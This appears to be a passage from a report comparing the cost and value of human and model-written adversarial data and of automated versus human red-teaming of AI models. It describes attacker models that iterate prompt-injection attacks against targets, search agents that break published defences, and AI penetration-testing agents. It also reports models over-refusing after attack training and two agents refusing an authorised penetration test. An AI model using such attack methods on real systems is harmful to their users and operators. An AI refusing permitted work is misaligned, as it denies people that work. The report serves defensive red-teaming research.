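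| Training data | Examples | Adversarial NLI | HANS | Diagnostics | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (ordinary human) | 393,000 | 32.4 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
| Adversarial NLI (human adversarial) | 163,000 | 55.2 | 80.6 | 65.7 | 77.1 |
| WANLI (model drafts, human labels) | 103,000 | 41.1 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 56.6 | 88.6 | 72.8 | 84.9 |

The model-drafted set beat a set of ordinary human examples almost four times its size on every test. It also beat the larger human adversarial set on the three tests that neither team had written. But the human adversarial set led by 14 points on questions that people had written to fool models.

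That lead has two possible explanations. The Adversarial NLI test comes from the same project as its training data, so a model trained on that data has an advantage on the test. Liu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 58% of the Adversarial NLI examples require outside knowledge, and using such knowledge is arguably a different skill from inference. Still, a sponsor who expects human attackers should give the Adversarial NLI score the most weight. Adding the model-drafted examples to the human ones raised that score by 1.4 points and greatly improved the other three.

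### Equal size and equal cost

Suppose that one human-written example improves a model as much as r model-written ones, and that a human-written example costs h dollars and a model-written one costs m dollars. With equal numbers of examples, human-written data improves the model more whenever r is more than 1. With equal spending, it does so only if r is more than h ÷ m.

WANLI gives a rough idea of the second threshold. Each example in the final set took about 2.2 human judgements at 8 cents each, or 18 cents in total. Kiela and colleagues put the price of a human adversarial inference example at about $1.00. So $20,000 would buy either all of WANLI or 20,000 human adversarial examples, and a human example would have to be worth about five and a half model-drafted ones to justify its price. This estimate relies on an assumed judgement time and leaves out the price of running GPT-3.

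Human-written training data tends to work better than the same amount of model-written data because a generator mostly imitates examples it has seen and its answers are wrong more often. In the synthetic question study, an answering model trained on 87,598 model-written questions had an F1 score of at most 44.1 on a test of questions that had fooled BERT. The same number of ordinary human questions gave 43.5, while the human set that included the 30,000 adversarial questions gave 65.3. That set was a third larger, but size alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point difference.

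For the same money, model-written data often gives better results than human-written data because each extra example costs so little. But the value of a human example depends on the test. With better filtering and 380,785 model-written questions, more than three for every human one, the score on the BERT test rose to 58.7, still 6.6 points below the score with human questions. On the ordinary SQuAD test, the model-written questions matched the human ones, at 87.0 against 86.9.

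Both kinds of data have diminishing returns. With the same filter, 15,000 synthetic questions gave 43.4 on that test, a gain of 15 points from 25 times as many questions. With human adversarial questions, scores levelled off at about 5,000 to 6,000 questions, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only half a point on average across the three adversarial tests.

This suggests buying human examples first and generating synthetic ones afterwards. The model-written questions added 3.7 points on those tests to a model already trained on all 30,000 human ones. At half a point per 2,000 human questions, people would have had to write at least 15,000 more to match that gain. *Beat the AI* paid at least 40 cents for each example that fooled the model, so the extra questions would have cost about $6,000, not counting the cost of checking them. Training the generator and the models that filtered its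 output very probably cost less.

The price advantage of model-written attacks shrinks when experts have to check them. The specialists cost $52 per successful attack, plus $23 for ten minutes of expert review, for a total of $75. If a model writes attacks for nothing but only half are real, each real one still costs $46 to confirm. A human attack then has to be worth only 1.6 model-written ones to justify its price. When a program can do the checking, a model-written attack costs little more than the computing time.

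### Attacks written during training

Models wrote all of the training attacks in IH-Challenge, the OpenAI project with the pooled bounty. Guo and colleagues first had a language model draft the tasks, each with a short program to grade the answers, and reviewed them by hand. During training, an attacker model without safety guardrails proposed a message, received feedback on whether the current version of GPT-5-Mini failed, and revised the message until it judged it good enough or used up its allowance. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message. The attacker never changed, but its attacks got harder because GPT-5-Mini was improving.

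The grading program solves the problem that Redwood could not, but it limits the training to rules that a program can check. The gains extended beyond those rules. The paid attackers described earlier succeeded on 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although no person wrote any of the training attacks.

Tests on older attacks written by people gave a similar result. Tensor Trust is a collection of attacks and defences from an online game. The retrained model resisted 94% of the Tensor Trust attacks on the highest-ranking instructions, up from 86%, and 91% of those on the developer's instructions, up from 76%. On conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models, its resistance to users' attempts to override the system or developer rose from about 84% to 95%. Its resistance stayed at 86% where the system's and developer's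 instructions conflicted.

This is good evidence that training on model-written attacks can protect a model against human attackers. The study can't show which source is better value, because it had no version trained on human-written attacks. The training also made the model worse in ordinary use. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

Guo and colleagues then tested the retrained model against a new attacker that used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as it trained. The model had learned to resist the kind of attacker it was trained against, but a more capable one could still succeed.

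*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) trains an attacker together with several different target models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the targets earn one for resisting and for finishing the user's task. Using several targets is meant to stop the attacker from learning the quirks of a single model. OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers of this kind to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.6.

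The researchers argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents are all so small that a model quickly learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. Their attacker, in scenarios it had not trained on, found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had, though a good attacker is not necessarily a good source of training data. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in other ways, so its robustness can't all be credited to the new method.

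The method is also expensive. The training run used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of its type, and its developers call it the largest documented safety training run. Few sponsors could pay for that, though a developer can spread the cost over every later model that trains against the attacker.

### Correct labels

Training a generator to write hard questions can also lead it to give more wrong answers. The researchers who produced the synthetic reading questions checked 30 from each of several generators. When the generator had learned only from human adversarial questions, 23 of the 30 were valid, compared with 28 when it had also seen ordinary questions. The gap could be partly luck because the samples are so small. The most common fault was a sensible question with the wrong answer.

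Software can remove many of these errors, but a strict filter also removes the best examples. If it keeps only the questions that six models all answer as intended, it keeps questions that models can already answer. The researchers got better results by keeping the doubtful questions and changing the answer where at least two of the six models agreed on another one. In samples of 15,000, this raised the score on the BERT test from 44.1 to 45.5. With all the questions each filter kept, the score rose from 54.6 to 57.6.

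Even with correct labels, a model trained only on attacks can learn to refuse everything that resembles one. Guo and colleagues included in their training data harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that was not secret. A sponsor who counted only successful attacks would have chosen the model trained without these requests, which had slightly higher average robustness (95.7% versus 94.1%) but a lower helpfulness score on safety-related conversations (61.3% versus 77.3%).

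### Variety and transfer

Human writers fall back on habits when they work quickly, and models have habits of their own. Liu and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal by training a simple program to guess the label from the second sentence alone, which should be no more accurate than random guessing (33%). The program was right 49.6% of the time on MultiNLI and 41.6% on an equal amount of WANLI, so the model-drafted examples contained weaker clues to the label. But they also contained new clues, including a link between certain labels and ordinary words such as "second" and "was". GPT-3 also struggled to write contradictions, which made up only 15% of the final set although the researchers had given it equal numbers of examples with each label to copy.

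A model can improve a great deal on attacks in the style it trained on without becoming much safer. *AutoRed* (2025) reports that a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 2,000 model-written attacks improved significantly on a test of similar prompts, which the researchers attribute to the shared style. In *Active Attacks* (2025), models trained on the output of most earlier learned attackers struggled against the researchers' newer one, while a model trained on the newer attacker's output resisted several of the older ones. These tests set one program against another, so they can't show what a person would find.

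*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that training on model-written data made Llama 2-chat 7B, a Meta model from 2023, more resistant to attacks, including attacks unlike that data. Its helpfulness fell by 0.5%, but the researchers expected that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would remove the drop.

Attacks used for training should also resemble what a real attacker could do. Unless restricted, an automated attacker will win by changing things no outsider controls, such as how the agent's own tools work. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI limited their attacker to one tool result or a few unimportant files, and gave no reward for attacks that broke these limits. The attacker could still sometimes see the target's full reasoning and token probabilities, which outsiders rarely can. Human red-teamers resemble real attackers more closely in some respects, but contest rules and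 cash prizes also shape their attacks.

### A test that a sponsor could run

A sponsor could test which source works best for its own model by spending the same amount on three training sets: one written by people, one written by a model, and one expanded from a small human set. Each budget has to include checking and computing. The sponsor should mix the same ordinary examples into each set to limit over-refusal. It would then train a copy of the target model on each set and randomly assign newcomers to attack the copies, as in the test of software-assisted examples.

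The generator should not have seen the newcomers' earlier work. The sponsor would compare the time taken to find each validated example that fools each copy, and how often each copy wrongly refuses harmless requests. If the copy trained on model-written examples holds up better against automated attacks but worse against people, those examples probably lack something that people think of.

The final step is cheap for a task that crowdworkers can do. The 2021 study paid 20 cents per question and 50 cents per confirmed success, so pay for its 3,092 questions against four models came to about $820, not counting the expert's checks or the platform's fees. Specialists attacking an AI agent would cost much more. At the $52 per success that Zhang and colleagues paid, collecting 25 successes against each of three copies would cost about $3,900, and more if the training had made the copies harder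 to attack.

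## When an automated attacker costs less than a human one

An automated attacker costs money to set up, then very little for each failure it finds. Human adversaries need less preparation, but the sponsor pays again for every failure they find. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how many failures the sponsor wants.

### The break-even point

Let F be the cost of setting up the automated attacker, h the human cost per success and a the automated cost per success. The two cost the same when:

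Number of successes = F ÷ (h − a)

Suppose an automated attacker costs $5,000 to set up and $2 in computing per success (both invented prices), while specialists cost $52 per success, as in *Render Before Reading*. The automated attacker saves $50 per success, so it breaks even after $5,000 ÷ $50 = 100 successes, at $5,200 for either method. For 20 successes, a sponsor would pay $1,040 for specialists or $5,040 for the automated attacker. For 1,000 successes, specialists would cost $52,000 and the automated attacker $7,000.

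The break-even point depends on which human attackers the program replaces. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost about $4.40 for each success they claimed, and at that price the program would need about 2,100 successes to break even. A harder target lowers the break-even point. If both methods need ten times as much effort, a human success costs $520 and an automated one $20, so the program breaks even after ten successes, provided it can still succeed against the target.

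Published setup costs are mostly well below $5,000. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an attacker that ran on strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and cost about $20 to prepare, not counting a subscription to Anthropic's coding tool. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports $115.85 for two searches that took about 15 hours, plus $1 to $3 to test each further model. One search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for GPUs.

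These figures cover computing but not the wages of the people who designed and ran the programs. At the $139 an hour that specialists cost, a sponsor whose engineer takes a week (about 36 hours) to adapt one of these programs spends about $5,000 on that work.

The sponsor may also have to pay for set-up more than once. *AutoRISE* spreads the cost of its search over every later target, but *Agent Against Agent* warns that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on models they did not train against. If each new release of the target needs another $5,000 of work and the sponsor wants only 60 successes from each, the program costs $5,120 per release and the specialists cost $3,120.

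### Adding the cost of checking

The $52 excludes expert review, which raised the cost of a validated human success to $83 in the earlier example, at $23 per review.

An expert check costs $23 even when a program wrote the attack. If half the program's apparent successes are real, each validated one costs ($2 + $23) ÷ 0.5 = $50, and the break-even point rises from 100 successes to 150. If only 30% are real, each validated one costs $83, the same as a human one, and the sponsor never recovers the set-up cost. Cheaper computing would barely help, because even if the attacks were free, about 28% of the apparent successes would have to be real to match the human cost.

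Automated attackers can easily produce false successes because they search for whatever raises their score. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, and one of their programs earned high scores with attacks that showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Judging is expensive even when models do it. In *AutoRISE*, three models scored every attempt, and the scoring accounted for 54% to 72% of the cost of each search.

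In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker that their university team entered in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. The attacker tried to make AI coding assistants write malicious code or explain how to carry out cyberattacks. An automatic code checker and human annotators both contributed to the official results.

| Tournament | Success rate from the code checker | Final success rate, with human judgements | Checker's share of the final rate |
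|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 27.83% | 39% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 34.93% | 82% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 12.29% | 63% |

The last column assumes that the annotators only added successes to those the checker had found. On that assumption, the checker found most of the accepted successes in the second and third tournaments but only about two in five in the first. The share varied too much for a sponsor relying on the checker alone to correct its count with a fixed multiplier.

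In the second tournament, the program ran 200 conversations with each of five targets. Paying an expert $139 an hour to spend five minutes reading each of the 1,000 conversations would cost about $11,600, or roughly $33 per accepted success. The program could have run ten times as many conversations for little more money, but someone would have had to judge them.

The team also built its own judge models, using about 3,000 labelled examples, because the attacker's next move depended on which attacks had worked. The judge they chose for malicious code caught 75% of it, and 88% of its flags were correct. They rejected another that caught 99% because more than a third of its flags were false and would have steered the attacker toward attacks that didn't work.

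### When the program stops finding anything new

The formula also counts repeats of the same failure, and only about one in four successes that Zhang and colleagues paid for was new.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an automated attacker can reach 60 distinct failures and that each success is equally likely to hit any of them. Each of its validated successes costs $50, as above, and set-up costs $5,000. People find a new failure with one validated success in four, at $333 per new failure.

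| Validated successes from the program | Distinct failures | Total cost of the program | Cost of its next new failure | Cost of people finding as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 19 | $6,100 | $70 | $6,200 |
| 60 | 38 | $8,000 | $140 | $12,700 |
| 113 | 51 | $10,650 | $330 | $17,000 |
| 200 | 58 | $15,000 | $1,400 | $19,300 |
| 300 | 60 | $20,000 | $7,700 | $19,900 |

The program breaks even at about 18 distinct failures. After about 113 successes, its next new failure costs as much as one found by a person, and the sponsor should stop it. A sponsor who leaves it running to 300 successes because each one seems cheap pays as much in total as people would have cost. Some real failures are easier to hit than others, so a real program would start repeating itself sooner. People repeat themselves too, so the table favors them by assuming that they find new failures at a constant rate.

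Nasr and colleagues let their automated search query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but its results mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. They suspect that extra queries would be more useful for running separate searches than for making each search longer.

A sponsor can also accept a lower success rate in exchange for more varied attacks. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Horal and colleagues' attacker succeeded 29.0% of the time when it rotated evenly through its types of attack, and 70.5% with the best of three methods that favoured the types that had been working. For the tournaments, Horal and colleagues chose a method that had succeeded 65.5% of the time, partly because it spread its attempts over more types.

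### People and programs on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why simply comparing success rates is misleading. First, human skill varies enormously, and most submissions to an open contest may come from beginners or from people who resubmit the same text, so the average understates what a good attacker can do. Second, the cost of an attempt differs between people and programs. A program may make many times more attempts than a person and still finish sooner or find more.

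Comparing attackers by success rate per attempt ignores how long each attempt takes. In a hypothetical case, a person who succeeds once in ten tries, at three minutes a try, needs 30 minutes per success, while a program that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, at one second a try, needs about 17 minutes. The program is faster even though the person's success rate is a hundred times higher.

The contestants and the automated search were compared on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. Together, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

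The 100% success rate overstates people's advantage over the search, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Repeated runs would also help the search. If each run had an independent 69% chance, four runs would break 99% of scenarios. The runs would not be independent in practice, because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot from run to run and expect several runs to help significantly.

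Contestants also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios. Their goal was harder than the search's because the contest's scoring rule also required the agent to finish the user's task.

The automated search was much stronger than the developers' own tests. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the search broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, a fixed, published attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded in 75% of tests. A sponsor who replaces people with a list of old attacks therefore does not get the kind of automated attacker described here.

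*Render Before Reading* (2026) shows what automated attackers add to the work of hired experts. Zhang and colleagues used two automated attackers and the seven red-teamers, then replayed every attack from either group against every model. The table shows how many of the 42 task pairs the attackers broke with the researchers' defence off and on.

| Target model | People only, defence off | People and programs, defence off | People only, defence on | People and programs, defence on |
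|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The paper reports these results as percentages and gives the total for the combined results as 45 pairs, but for these four models the percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs only if the total is 42.

Programs raised the total from 99 distinct failures to 119, and 15 of the extra 20 came from GPT-5.4 mini with the defence off. They added none on the two strongest models, but those models faced only replays of attacks that the programs had developed against weaker models. The result therefore doesn't show that a program aimed directly at GPT-5.5 would fail.

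Zhang and colleagues publish no automated-only count for the same 42 pairs, so nobody can tell how many of the 99 failures the programs would have found without people. They do report each program's results on a different set of tasks. One program, which learned by trial and reward, succeeded 27.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 5.6% against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the defence off. These appear to be averages over individual attacks, whereas in the human figures a pair counts as broken if any one of 386 attacks worked, which makes people look better.

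The other program, a search agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came closer to the experts' results. With the defence on, its best single attack broke 21.3% of 75 pairs on GPT-5.4 mini, while all the experts' attacks together broke 21.4% of 42 pairs. The tasks differed, and the researchers picked the program's best attack after seeing the results. But the program had written only 225 attacks for each model and delivery method, while the experts submitted 2,894 across four models. The paper gives no price for either program, though it says cost limited the search to 25 tasks on each test.

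### Models trained to attack

The best result for automation is that OpenAI's trained attacker beat human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, removed the human-written attack from each, and had models write new ones. Their attacker also beat GPT-5.5, which was told to attack but had no special training. They add that these results don't show it is better than human red-teamers in general.

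The contest's entrants are a poor proxy for well-paid specialists, and they wrote their attacks for the models of late 2025. If the researchers replayed those attacks against newer models, only the program could adapt to its target.

If training an automated attacker cost $10 million (an invented price), it would need about 200,000 successes to break even against specialists who cost $52 per success. A company testing one product needs far fewer.

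*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* cites a 2025 study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose whether to automate, the gap may partly reflect skill, because people who can write an attack program probably know more to begin with, and participants may have automated the challenges that suited a program. The same paper cites a test in which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on some difficult ones. That ratio is a poor guide to total cost if it leaves out the work of building and checking the program.

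### Penetration testing as an outside case

Penetration testers break into computer networks, with the owner's permission, to find flaws before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The flaws were in ordinary software, not AI models, but both groups attacked the same network and the paper reports the costs.

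The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18.21 an hour when it used GPT-5 and $59 an hour when it combined several models. They compare these figures with the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034, about $60 an hour for a 40-hour week. The $59 set-up ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the cheaper one beat half of them. Other agents did much worse. Two refused the task, one found nothing, and another stopped in under 20 minutes.

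Each ARTEMIS set-up submitted 11 findings in the ten hours that counted. Nine of the $59 set-up's findings were valid, as were six of the cheaper one's. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings, and only two of their 71 submissions were wrong.

| | Cost per hour | Valid findings in ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $18.21 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $59 | 9 | $66 |
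| Professionals, at the average salary | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Professionals, at the $2,000 each received | $200 | 6.9 | $290 |

The agents' hourly costs include only model use. A member of the research team also watched every run to stop it if it did damage. If that person also earned $60 an hour, a valid finding would cost about $130 with either set-up. That is more than it would cost with a professional on an average salary, but less than half of what it cost with the study's own participants. If one person could safely watch four agents, a valid finding would cost about $55 with the GPT-5 set-up. The comparison therefore depends more on how many agents a person can supervise than on the price of the models.

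Each side also missed flaws that the other found. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of Windows machines. ARTEMIS had trouble with the graphical interface, so it missed this flaw and reported minor problems on the same system instead. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones, an error that a person looking at the screen would rarely make. Both ARTEMIS set-ups found a flaw in an old server whose page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up on that server, though six of them found the same flaw in a newer one.

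Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 set-up hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed, and it found all four at least once. Its difficulty was in identifying where to look, which suggests that an expert may be more useful spending an hour pointing a program at promising places than competing with it.

The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the agents ran on models from 2025. Lin and colleagues expect better computer-using agents to remove many of the problems with graphical interfaces.

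### When people still earn their cost

People cost less than an automated attacker when the sponsor wants to collect only a few failures. In the invented example, collecting 15 distinct failures costs $5,000 with people and about $5,900 with the program. People also cost less when the product changes so often that the sponsor has to rebuild the attacker before its savings have covered the cost of building it.

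Human attackers are also worth their price when only an expert can recognise a failure and most of the program's claimed successes are false. At the prices above, this holds when fewer than about 30% of the claimed successes are real. Before paying for a larger run, a sponsor can estimate that share by having an expert read 100 of them, for about $2,300.

The case for human attackers is strongest when a sponsor wants to claim that a safeguard holds. Nasr and colleagues' automated search failed in nine of their 29 scenarios, and people succeeded in all nine. A sponsor who had tested only with the search would have wrongly judged those scenarios safe. Several independent runs might have left fewer failures, but the study doesn't show that they would have left none.

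Combining automated and human attackers is often cheaper than using either alone. If the sponsor in the example wants 70 distinct failures, the program isn't enough, because it can find only 60. People alone would cost about $23,300. Running the program until it finds 51 and then hiring people to find the other 19 would cost about $17,000, provided that people don't spend time rediscovering the program's failures. The sponsor should therefore show them the program's results before they start.
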